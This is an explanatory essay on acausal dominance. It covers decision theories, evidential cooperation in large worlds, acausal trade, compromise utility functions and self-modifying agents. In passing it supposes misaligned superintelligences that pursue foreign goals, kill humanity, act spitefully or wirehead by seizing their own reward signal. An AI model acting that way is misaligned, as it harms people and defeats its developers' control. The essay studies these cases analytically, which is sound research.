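# Shaping an AI's decision theory, bargaining or values when its conduct depends mostly on reasoning about other agents

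## What would it mean for an AI's conduct to depend mostly on other agents?

Acausal dominance is the hypothesis that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would decide most of what it does by reasoning about other powerful agents, most of them too far away for it ever to meet or signal. It is called "acausal" because the AI and these distant agents cannot physically affect each other. In 2018, when the online magazine Edge asked its contributors for "the last question", Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major funder of AI safety research, asked whether a superintelligent AI's behaviour would be "mostly determined by the results of its reasoning" about the other superintelligent AIs.

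The question covers agents that the AI may well meet, such as a rival company's system or a foreign government's. Agents that meet can talk, sign contracts, watch each other and retaliate. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect such encounters to become more common and higher-stakes as AI controls more of the world. The question also covers agents the AI can never contact, because they are too far away for any signal to arrive or are in a separate universe, if other universes exist. The AI can only reason about these agents, and it isn't obvious why doing so should change how it acts.

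Alignment is the effort to give an AI the values its makers intend, and much of its appeal rests on the assumption that an AI's values largely determine its conduct. That assumption would be weaker for an AI that acted mainly on its conclusions about other agents, and some of the effort might then be better directed at something other than the AI's values.

### Values, decision theory and bargaining policy

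A developer could try to influence an AI's values, its decision theory and its bargaining policy. Its values are what it wants. Its decision theory is the rule it uses to pick an option, given what it wants and believes. Its bargaining policy is the rules it follows for making demands, commitments and concessions and for answering threats.

Two AIs can have the same values and still respond differently to a threat, so examining their values alone would not reveal the difference. Suppose both care only about how many malaria nets reach the people who need them, and hold the same beliefs about everything else. A criminal tells each of them that he will burn a warehouse holding 10,000 nets unless it pays him the price of 1,000. One AI compares the outcomes and pays, which leaves it 9,000 nets better off than if the warehouse had burned. The other follows a fixed policy of never paying. If the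 criminal is serious, that policy loses 10,000 nets on this occasion, but a criminal who can foresee the refusal has little reason to make the threat at all.

Decision theory is similarly independent of values, at least in principle, so agents can use the same theory to pursue different goals. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) imagines twenty pure sadists who reason alike and play a game in which the prize is time spent torturing a victim. A good decision theory leads them to cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture. Oesterheld also notes that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that choices should take account of more than their physical effects, yet want quite different things.

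Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen use this separation in their research plan, *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, on the charitable grants website Manifund. They want to start with AIs' decision theory. Possible later projects include giving AIs values that lend themselves to trade, in case alignment fails, and getting AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before.

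Decision theory and bargaining are harder to separate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that agents who follow that theory resist extortion without a special rule against it. A developer who changed an AI's decision theory might therefore also change how it responds to the warehouse threat.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

The case that divides decision theories most plainly is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a twin. Yudkowsky and Soares put an agent and her twin in separate rooms, with no way to communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's own payoffs are these:

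| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the option with the best physical effects. Nothing she does in her room can affect the other room, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

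Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the option that would be the best news about the world, including news about how similar agents choose. Suppose she thinks the twin is 99% likely to do whatever she does. She cooperates, because she can then expect $990,000. If she defected, she could expect only $11,000, because she would have learned that her twin probably defected too.

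A logical decision theory reaches the same choice for a different reason. In the best-known one, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would be best, given that every copy of the procedure returns the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees one display 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 knows what the other will display. If the twins' shared procedure returns "cooperate", both get a million.

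The twin need not be perfect. Oesterheld works out how alike two players must be for cooperation to pay by EDT's lights. Let *b* be what cooperating gives the other player and *c* what it costs oneself. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) for the probability that the other cooperates if I defect. Then cooperation is worth it when

[P(C|C) − P(C|D)] × *b* > *c*.

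The bracket measures acausal influence, which is how strongly one agent's choice is evidence about the choice of another agent it cannot physically affect. If each player is 80% likely to match the other, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit has to exceed five-thirds of the cost. In the million-dollar game, the benefit is a thousand times the cost, so a bracket of just over 0.001 is enough.

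With AI, the set-up is more realistic than it sounds. Two copies of one trained model are about as close to twins as anything outside a thought experiment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives AIs built on the same base model as a natural example of agents that share decision-making routines.

EDT and FDT disagree in other cases. In one, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion, unlike a twin, does not run her decision procedure. Some defenders of EDT reply that someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. The disagreement matters little for cooperation between similar reasoners, and Oesterheld's argument is meant to work under most non-causal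 theories.

Philosophers still disagree about whether CDT is correct, and the case they argue over most is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box holding $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in the closed one. EDT and FDT agents take only the closed box and nearly always get the $1,000,000.

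Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Experiments cannot settle the matter, because if two identical players cooperate and get rich, a causal theorist will point out that each would have done better still by defecting, given what the other did.

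An agent following any of these theories can also be updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned some piece of information. Oesterheld illustrates this with a bet called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, most agents, including EDT agents, refuse because paying would now only lose them $100. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, on average.

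Updatelessness matters here because knowledge can destroy acausal influence. Suppose someone credibly tells each player in a game among similar reasoners what the others are about to do. A player's own choice then gives them no further evidence about the others' choices, so they all defect and end up worse off than if they had been told nothing. Players who had already decided to cooperate whatever they heard would avoid this outcome. A superintelligent AI would presumably learn a great deal about other agents, and how it treats that knowledge could determine whether it still has any reason to cooperate with them.

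### From a puzzle to a claim about a large universe

This seldom comes up on Earth. People rarely deal with anyone who thinks enough like them, and they usually have better evidence about others than their own choices provide. Oesterheld accepts this and therefore considers agents beyond Earth.

He starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike receive the same letter. Each can send back a C (cooperate), which gives every other player $2, or a D (defect), which gives the sender $5. Each player gets $5 if all defect and 19 × $2 = $38 if all cooperate. Hofstadter uses the term "superrationality" for cooperating on the ground that the others reason as you do.

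The twenty players could also be civilisations. Several theories in physics imply a universe far larger than the part we can observe. In the least exotic of them, space is infinite, and others add further universes with different physical constants. In a large enough world, some inhabitants will reason much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She could use her resources to produce one more unit of what she wants, or a hundred units of the art, science and friendship that people elsewhere value. Somewhere else, a lover of art has filled her world with interesting things but neglected the suffering in it. If the two women think alike, each has reason to promote what the other values, because doing so is evidence that the other does the same.

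This is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Weak correlations between agents' choices may be enough, since there could be so many of them. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, that agent can expect ten million more cooperators. People disagree about whether human choices are correlated even that strongly with those of distant strangers. Oesterheld also argues that all the cooperators should pursue the same weighted sum of their values, called a compromise utility function.

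Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives the idea a mathematical form, and with it the clearest handle on the word "dominance". Take *n* agents in separate universes. In simplified notation, the expected utility of any one of them is

EU = *u*(own) + (*n* − 1) × *ū*(others),

where *u*(own) is what the agent achieves for its values at home and *ū*(others) is what it expects a single other agent, of unknown type, to achieve for those same values. When *n* is huge the second term swamps the first. Nearly everything the agent cares about then depends on what others do. The formula does assume that value adds up across places, as it does for someone who wants as much happiness as possible in total. It would not hold for someone who cares about average happiness.

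However large the second term is, it affects an agent's choice only if that choice is evidence about other agents' choices or is logically tied to them. Treutlein also looks at the standard equilibrium of game theory, in which each agent takes the others' behaviour as fixed. In that equilibrium, every agent pursues its own values in its own universe and ignores the others. So a strict CDT agent could know that 99.99% of what it values depends on other agents and still act as though it were alone.

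Acausal trade is related to ECL but relies on prediction rather than correlation. In ECL, an agent treats its own helping as evidence that similar agents help too. In acausal trade, an agent helps another because it predicts that the other will help in return, and the other makes the same prediction about it, so the two need not be alike. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia, gives an example with one agent whose goal takes mostly time and another whose goal takes mostly space. Either may have plenty of the resource it has little use for. If each can work out that the other would reciprocate, the agent with surplus space devotes it to the other's goal, and the agent with surplus time does the same.

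Such a trade requires more of the parties than ECL does. Each has to predict the other well, and the weaker must be able to offer something the stronger values enough to trade for. The reasoning is also circular, since each party's choice depends on its forecast of the other's. Computer scientists have shown that two programs able to read each other's code can sometimes overcome this circularity and cooperate. ECL does not require a model of any particular partner, or that the agents who receive help be the ones who give it. An agent can have reason to help others who could never help it, because its doing so is evidence that other agents, whom it cannot repay, will help it.

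It is unclear how deep the difference between ECL and acausal trade goes. Oesterheld allows that superrational cooperation may be a special case of acausal trade in which similarity takes the place of prediction. Using the correlation behind ECL may also weaken it, because an agent that has noticed the correlation and acts on it is no longer quite like one that has not. The agent must then consider whether the others have noticed it too and what they think of agents like itself, which is close to mutual prediction. ECL and acausal trade still differ at least in how knowledge affects cooperation. A trader wants to know as much as possible about how its partner decides, whereas an agent engaged in ECL can lose its reason to cooperate by learning what the others have chosen.

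### How much dominance, and on what conditions

Acausal dominance comes in degrees. In a weak form, an AI that pursued its own goals might spare distant agents an outcome they hate when doing so barely set back those goals. In a stronger form, it might give a tenth of its resources to projects it doesn't itself care about. In the strongest form, an observer could hardly guess the AI's original goals from its actions. Tallinn's word "mostly" describes something close to the strongest form, but weaker forms could still matter to a developer.

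All of this requires many distant agents. Cosmology makes their existence likely but not certain, and Oesterheld argues that even someone who gives it a 50% chance should lean towards acting as if they exist, because choices matter more if they do. If there were no distant agents, the answer to Tallinn's question could still be yes because of the AIs that a superintelligence actually meets. The hypothesis would then lose its strange part and involve only ordinary rivalry and diplomacy.

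The AI must also have universe-wide values, meaning that it cares about what happens everywhere. Distant agents have nothing to offer an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, or only about events on Earth, because it gains nothing from what happens in a place it will never see. The AI in turn must be able to produce something where it is that those agents want, on terms that leave both sides better off.

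A strict causal reasoner ignores agents it cannot affect, so an AI whose conduct depends on such agents needs a non-causal decision theory or a substitute for one. One possible substitute is uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might predict the player's choice by simulating the player. An agent that follows causal decision theory and suspects it is the simulation may take only the closed box, because its choice would then physically cause the predictor to fill the real box. Oesterheld notes that this works only if the simulated agent still cares about the real agent's payout. An AI unsure whether some distant power is simulating it could reason the same way.

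Last, the AI has to be good enough at reasoning about the other agents to form some idea of which ones exist, what they want and how they decide, without observing any of them. Humans can do little more than make educated guesses, such as that most agents prefer more resources to fewer. Much of the case for dominance therefore depends on how much better a superintelligence would be at a task whose results nobody has ever been able to check.

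### Cosmic norms and ordinary decency

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most ambitious version of the idea. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. They could influence our region without reaching it. Suppose a member of the host controls some place that our AI cares about, and treats that place better or worse according to its model of how our AI behaves. An AI that realises this has a reason to behave well. Bostrom thinks norms might grow out of many such dependencies, much as they do among people, and he argues that humanity has both moral and self-interested reasons to build AI that respects them.

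He suggests in his appendix that the host plausibly cares less about which goals a new AI has than about how cooperative it is. This bears directly on what developers should shape. Cooperativeness, he adds, may depend partly on the AI's decision theory, and also on how easily its goals are satisfied. Most people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred, and an agent with similar preferences is easier to coexist with than one that always wants more.

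Bostrom offers this as an outline, and *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, lists the assumptions it requires. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to discover them. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. The critique treats coordination without contact as the most speculative route to shared norms, because radically different civilisations might follow different decision theories and model one another badly. The objection applies to acausal dominance in general, since correlation and prediction both get harder as minds grow less alike.

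Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has proved theorems about when such cooperation is possible, doubts that these considerations should carry much weight. Critch thinks deals between individual civilisations are an inefficient way to take part in any acausal society, and that it would be simpler for everyone to reason about which norms nearly all agents could accept. Many of those norms would be familiar, such as being honest, avoiding violence and staying out of other people's territory unless they consent. Critch calls this acausal normalcy, and argues that on most views people hold about AI safety, acausal considerations are not particularly dominant and mainly add some support for ordinary decency. Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms unprompted, so people would still need to work on making AI safe.

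Critch's claim does not directly contradict acausal dominance, because his claim is chiefly about what should guide people now, whereas dominance is a forecast about what will guide a superintelligence. An AI could act mostly on its conclusions about distant agents and conclude that it should be honest and leave alone what belongs to others. The practical disagreement is over whether developers need to do anything special to bring that about. The discussion below assumes that acausal dominance holds, fully or in part, and covers how this would change work on an AI's values, decision theory and bargaining.

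## How much would an AI's values still matter?

Cooperation may reduce how much an AI's original values matter, but it does not make aligning a cooperating AI nearly pointless. If every cooperating agent ends up pursuing the same compromise, an AI built to promote human flourishing and one that came to value paperclips by accident would both maximise the same mixture of everyone's goals, and so behave alike.

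### The compromise utility function

The compromise utility function of *n* agents is a weighted sum of their individual utility functions:

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ.

Each λ is a weight of zero or more, and a larger weight means the agent's values count for more. Oesterheld derives this form from the modest condition that if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must not rank it lower. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, any compromise that meets this condition and ranks gambles consistently must be a weighted sum.

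The theorem would still let an agent give all the weight to itself. Oesterheld objects that agents who favour themselves even slightly waste opportunities. Suppose two agents in matching positions each choose between taking 100 and giving the other 101. If both give, both get 101. But if each counts its own values 2% more heavily than the other's, both take the 100.

Treutlein proves a more general version for values that add up across regions. If each agent's options vary smoothly, the outcome can be efficient (nobody could gain without somebody else losing) only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum. Otherwise, some agents could still make a useful swap. For example, if our AI could make two more units of happiness by giving up one of art, and a distant AI could make one more unit of art by giving up one of happiness, together they could gain a unit of happiness without losing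 any art.

Choosing the weights is harder because utility has no natural scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 leaves its choices unchanged but makes the agent count a hundred times as much in the sum. One remedy is to rescale every utility function to have the same variance. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave an agent worse off than it would be without the deal. In one of his two-player games, maximizing the rescaled sum gives one player −1, but that player could get 0 by ignoring the deal, so a rational player would ignore it.

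He therefore models the choice as a bargain. Each agent has a disagreement point, which is what it gets without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point, and he can then work out the weights from that outcome. In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the number of units spent on her goals, whoever spends them, while Bob's utility has diminishing returns. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends 1.85 of her units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3.15 of his on hers, which raises their utilities to about 11.3 and 3.85.

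Agents who never meet cannot negotiate, but Treutlein still uses bargaining theory because similar agents elsewhere might also settle on a simple solution backed by plausible axioms. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology and that no theorem supports it.

### Two regions, two values

Suppose we value X. An example with made-up numbers shows how much X is lost when an AI has the wrong values. Our region of the universe and a distant one each hold 100 units of resources. Whoever runs the distant region also wants X. Our AI wants X if it is aligned and something else, Z, if it is misaligned. Each unit of resources can make 3 X or 1 Z in our region, and 1 X or 3 Z in the distant one.

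| Our AI wants | Do the regions cooperate? | Our region makes | Distant region makes | Total X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | No need | 300 X | 100 X | 400 |
| Z | Yes | 300 X | 300 Z | 300 |
| Z | No | 100 Z | 100 X | 100 |

If the AI has the wrong values, we lose 300 X without cooperation and 100 X with it. The misaligned AI makes X because the deal brings it 300 Z, whereas it could have made only 100 Z by itself. In return, the distant region makes Z with resources that would otherwise have made 100 X, so even a perfectly cooperative misaligned AI is worse for us than an aligned one.

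Cooperation reduces the loss from misalignment only because the rates differ. If every rate is 1, an aligned AI brings the total to 200 X. A misaligned AI that doesn't cooperate leaves 100 X, all from the distant region. If the two regions swap tasks, the total is still 100 X, now made here. Misalignment therefore lowers the total by 100 X with or without cooperation. Oesterheld has a similar result in a simplified case where all the agents face the same choice and decide alike. An agent that can help either itself or one other agent chosen at random should help the other only when it can do so more efficiently.

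Nobody knows how much the rates differ in reality, but they might differ enormously in one case. Living humans exist here and perhaps nowhere else within the AI's reach. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, suggests that an AI sympathetic to this kind of cooperation might give humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia" instead of killing everyone. That would use very little of what the AI controls. The AI would have a reason to do it only if some distant agents specifically cared about preserving civilisations like ours, and cared more about that than about other uses of the same resources.

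### Who sets the weights

With more than two agents, the effect of one AI's values also depends on how the cooperators choose the weights. Suppose they weight each value by the resources of the agents who actually hold it, and divide resources in proportion to the weights. If agents that want X run 400 of 1,000 equal regions, X gets 400 regions' worth of resources. If our AI was counted among those agents but turns out to want Z, X gets 399.

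With a million regions, the change in X's share would be a thousand times smaller, but the total would be a thousand times larger, so the loss would still be one region's worth. Cooperation may reduce how much X that represents, as it did in the two-region example, but it doesn't eliminate the loss. One region is a tiny fraction of the total, but it is all a developer could have influenced directly if nobody cooperated.

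The cooperators could instead set the weights from behind a veil of ignorance, as if none of them yet knew what it wanted or how much it controlled. In Treutlein's full model, where agents are unsure of one another's values, each set of values is weighted by its prior probability, which is how likely an agent was to hold those values before anyone checked. If that probability is 40% for X, then X gets about 400 regions' worth of resources whether or not our AI wants X, provided that our AI joins, so the effect of changing one AI's values approaches zero.

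A powerful agent might not accept such terms. Oesterheld notes that a millionaire would lose from a compromise that gave equal weight to her wishes and a beggar's, since she would spend half her fortune on the beggar and get little back. Groups can also refuse. In one of Treutlein's examples, the Nash solution gives two players 4.33 each and a third 5.67. The third player can do little for the other two, who could get 5 each by making a deal without him. If agents can choose their partners, the compromise may give little weight to those with little to offer, and so favour the powerful again.

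An example from Oesterheld shows what keeping to the veil would require. Two agents will each receive a pair of buttons controlling a machine that makes only one flavour of cake, and neither knows which flavour. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. Each agent can press only one of its buttons. One sends a portion to the agent who presses it, and the other sends a 20% larger portion to the other agent.

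Say a portion is worth 2 to someone who prefers the flavour and 1 to someone who doesn't, and both flavours are equally likely. Two selfish agents average 1.5 each. If they agree beforehand to maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities, all the cake goes to whoever likes it more, and they average 2.2. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 can expect nothing from the agreement and would prefer new weights on their utilities. If both always readjusted the weights after learning the flavour, so that each sent the larger portion to the other, they would average only 1.8.

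So the agents do best by sticking to weights that one of them will later regret, as an updateless agent would. An AI that learned how much it controlled before asking which compromise to join would be in agent 1's position on the second day. Oesterheld doubts that such discoveries would shift the weights much, because nobody can learn much about the opportunities across a whole multiverse, though a superintelligence might learn more than he expects.

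For people who accept the reasoning behind ECL, alignment work would still have a point even if the weights were chosen from behind the veil. If developers on many planets think alike, one team's decision to work on alignment is evidence that many others decide the same. AIs across the universe would then end up with their makers' values more often, which would change the prior probabilities that the weights depend on.

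### Whether the AI takes part at all

All of this assumes that the misaligned AI joins the compromise, and an AI without universe-wide values has no reason to. Finnveden counts values as universe-wide only if large enough effects on distant places would dominate, and not just influence, the choice between actions. Suppose the misaligned AI in the two-region example instead has purely local values and wants Z only in its own region. The 300 Z that the distant region could make are worth nothing to it, so it makes 100 Z at home and the total of X falls to 100.

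Extending the AI's concern for Z to the distant region would therefore bring us 200 more X, if its decision theory let it cooperate. Correcting its goal from Z to X after that would bring only another 100. These figures depend on the rates I chose for the example, but they show that how widely an AI's values apply can matter more than what it values.

Nobody knows which kind a misaligned AI would have. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects AI values to depend on what the makers want and what they can build. Because evolved creatures' values are complicated, many civilisations may settle for a simple approximation, or for a method by which the AI learns values indirectly. Some failures would leave an AI caring little about anything elsewhere. One is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal and wants nothing more.

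Values can also be mixed. Finnveden thinks most people care partly about their own surroundings and partly about the universe at large, and he offers his conclusions as advice for acting on the second concern. An AI with mixed values might similarly devote only some of its resources to cooperation.

The content of an AI's values also matters, because distant agents can help the AI only if they can work out what it wants and are able to supply it. Oesterheld points out that a value system whose content is very uncertain will have little influence on others' decisions, even if it has a high weight. If an AI's goal were so peculiar that no distant agent would guess it, the AI could expect almost no help from them and would have little reason to cooperate with them.

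### Does it matter which universe-wide values win?

Finnveden claims that it matters less which universe-wide values come to control the future. He imagines two factions, A and B, competing for influence on one planet. A supporter of A can put money into the contest or into something both factions want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On another planet, a supporter of B faces the same choice. If the two think alike, A's supporter choosing the shared goal reduces A's influence on the first planet, but is evidence that B's supporter does the same, which increases A's influence on the second. Both planets are also safer. The winning side may also later cooperate with the other's values if there are gains from doing so.

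He thinks this has only minor consequences in practice. He doesn't see rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, as a contest between universe-wide values. Which side he prefers depends mostly on who is more likely to cause a catastrophe and who is more likely to build a society capable of careful moral thought.

The factions are also both human, whereas a misaligned AI has a different kind of mind and faces different decisions. A human's choice may therefore be hardly any evidence of what distant misaligned AIs do. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave people reason to care more than half as much about a random AI's values as about their own. The AI might also lack universe-wide values or have no interest in cooperating. He concludes that ECL is unlikely to reduce the usefulness of preventing misalignment by more than half.

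No calculation supports this judgement, but the two-region example shows why it is reasonable. There, cooperation removes two-thirds of the loss from misalignment only because the rates favour a swap and the misaligned AI is certain to join. If the chance of it joining were just 30%, the expected loss would be 240 X, compared with 300 X if cooperation were impossible.

ECL may give people a reason to favour some values over others. Some people have a complicated idea of a good future but think suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Finnveden supposes that ten times as many agents share such a person's view of suffering as share their idea of a good future, and that those agents are half as correlated with the person on average. Working against suffering would then be five times as valuable as before, relative to working for the good future. An AI that made the same calculation would put more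 effort into widely shared concerns, and its developers would have a reason to care whether its values included any.

### Making an AI easier to live with

If alignment may fail, a developer could try to at least give the AI values that let others get along with it. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden's list of possible measures includes keeping the AI from being spiteful or from refusing to compromise because of its values. He guesses that ECL makes work of this general kind 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. These measures would change an AI's goals, which safe Pareto improvements are meant to leave alone.

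Spite has had the most detailed treatment. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines it as an intrinsic wish to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. The wish may be aimed at everyone, at a particular group, or at those who seem to have done wrong. Because a spiteful agent values its opponent's losses, it minds a destructive conflict less. Spite can also prevent a trade. Suppose the misaligned AI in the two-region example dislikes each unit of X as much as it likes a unit of Z. The deal would yield 300 units of each, and refusing would yield 100 of each. Both outcomes are worth zero to the AI, so it has no reason to agree. If it disliked X any more than that, it would refuse.

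Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training could produce spite by accident. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest against its rivals, harming a rival helps an AI as much as improving its own performance. An AI that imitates people may pick up their habit of taking revenge even when it harms them. An AI can also benefit from a reputation for fighting even when that leaves it worse off, because others give in sooner. Developers could respond by scoring AIs on absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering out human examples of pointless retaliation.

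These measures need few resources, but they would be hard to get right. An AI that never punished cheating would be easy to exploit, so developers would need a test to distinguish justified punishment from spite. Rivals might also offer an aligned AI worse deals if they knew it was forgiving. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may never find out how the AI was trained.

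A bigger doubt is whether developers who had failed to give an AI the right goals could still influence how spiteful it was. If an AI's early habits become its final goals, developers would have to predict which habits training produces and what goals those habits become. If early habits have no lasting effect, developers would have to rely on the final goals resembling what the training rewarded. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that either would work. They focus on preferences anyway because an agent tends to protect its preferences, so a change that took hold might last.

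Diminishing returns are another candidate. Treutlein compares agents whose utility rises with the square root of the resources spent on their values with agents whose utility rises with the logarithm, which flattens out faster. Suppose there are two value systems and each agent thinks half of the others hold the opposite one. His formulas give gains from cooperation of 41% in the square-root case and, with a billion units of resources, 93% in the logarithmic case. If each agent thinks only a quarter hold the opposite values, the gains fall to 5% and 30%. Logarithmic agents gain more because they lose little by sharing. One that gives away half of its billion units loses only about 3% of the utility it could have produced by keeping them all.

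However, the returns have to diminish separately in each region. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something in the whole universe might conclude that others had already made enough, and distant agents would then have nothing more to offer it. Treutlein's model leaves out such values because they aren't a sum of separate values for each region. Training an AI to be "easily satisfied" could therefore make it a worse partner for distant agents, even if it made the AI safer for those nearby.

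Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) takes the idea of easily satisfied values furthest. Its "Hail Mary", named after a desperate long pass in American football, is a plan for developers who cannot specify good values. They would build an AI that wants to do what superintelligences elsewhere would want it to do. Bostrom proposes doing this through value porosity, which means making the AI's values easy for outsiders to influence. For example, the AI might care greatly about something that distant agents could provide using very few resources. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, presented the idea as a way to use acausal trade if the world needs a solution to the control problem before it has one it can trust.

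In the two-region example, if one unit of the distant region's resources could give a porous AI more than it could ever make for itself, the distant region would have 99 units left for X. The total would be 399 X, one short of perfect alignment. But agents with unpleasant aims could obtain the AI's services for just as few resources. Bostrom therefore considers how the AI should combine the wishes of different superintelligences, and how it might filter for those friendly to humans. That filter brings back part of the original difficulty, since somebody has to specify what counts as friendly.

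Some researchers use "fussiness" for how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy, but they don't agree on how to measure it. One measure is the share of possible outcomes the agent would find acceptable, and another is how much it demands in a deal. The choice of measure matters, for example, when an AI has purely local values. Distant agents can do almost nothing to upset such an AI, which makes it as unfussy as possible by one standard, but they also have almost no way to please it. A developer mainly worried about conflict might welcome this, but one who hoped that distant agents would reward the AI for sparing humanity would not.

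### Where values and decision theory run together

An agent can in principle combine any goal with any decision theory, but a developer can't treat the two as separate projects. In the two-region example, our misaligned AI serves X only if it cares about the distant region and also treats its own choice as evidence about what happens there. Universe-wide values with CDT leave 100 X, as do local values with EDT, so a developer who changed only the values or only the decision theory would achieve nothing. Universe-wide values with EDT give 300 X.

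A change in values can also produce the same conduct as a change in decision theory. Suppose the AI valued X for its own sake as much as Z. It would make X at home even under CDT, because a unit of resources there yields three times as much X as Z. It would behave like an AI that cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that others cooperate, until both learned that nobody elsewhere was cooperating. The first AI would then keep making X, while the second might stop unless it was updateless.

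This makes it hard to say how much universe-wide or less spiteful values would be worth in a misaligned AI without knowing which decision theory it will use, which may not be the one it had at the end of training.

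## Would a capable AI correct a bad decision theory by itself?

An AI that is bad at arithmetic will probably improve as it becomes more capable, because its mistakes keep it from achieving its goals. An AI with the wrong values has no such reason to correct them, since it would judge any new values by its current ones and find them worse. If decision theory is like arithmetic, early work on an AI's decision theory is wasted, because a superintelligence would reach the right one wherever it started. If decision theory is more like values, the starting point could permanently affect the AI's conduct, so developers would have a reason to choose it carefully.

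Choosing how to make decisions is itself a decision, so an AI that could rewrite its own code could compare decision theories and install whichever one it judged best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) agrees that an intelligent system would want to improve how it decides, but argues that it can end up with the wrong decision theory because it has to make the comparison using the one it already has.

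### What a CDT agent does when it can rewrite itself

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy it and that it will then play against the copy. If it does nothing, both will defect and the agent will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2. The CDT agent rewrites itself because doing so physically causes the copy to cooperate.

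Now suppose the agent misses this chance and can next rewrite itself only after the copying. Its goals and opponent are the same, but changing its own code can no longer affect the copy's code. It therefore doesn't rewrite itself, and both defect. The copy reasons identically and would rewrite itself if the original did, but a CDT agent ignores this because neither rewrite causes the other.

At any moment, a CDT agent wants to bind its future self to whichever policy has the best physical effects from then on. If it rewrites itself to follow that policy, the resulting decision procedure is called son-of-CDT. Son-of-CDT cooperates with copies made after the rewrite. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the closed box if the predictor bases her prediction on examining the rewritten agent, but it takes both boxes if she made her prediction before the rewrite.

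This boundary depends on physical influence, although Soares and Fallenstein describe it in terms of time. Son-of-CDT would ignore an agent in a galaxy that no signal from here can reach, even if that agent made its choice a billion years after the rewrite. Son-of-CDT might even treat two neighbours differently when both correctly forecast what it will do, one by watching it and the other by studying an old copy of its code. It has a reason to build a good reputation with the first, but its behaviour can't affect what the second finds in the old code.

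A blackmailer could take advantage of this. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a rogue researcher has an AI's original source code and a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if he is confident that the AI would pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before he decides. It would do well to make itself refuse to pay, because a researcher who could predict this rewrite from the original code would not release the virus.

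A CDT agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, because the researcher's forecast is based on its old code and the rewrite can't change that forecast. If he has concluded that the AI will pay, he will deploy the virus whatever the AI does now, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent certain of being blackmailed would even pay $49 million to stop someone from programming it to refuse, since it thinks refusing would cost it an extra $50 million.

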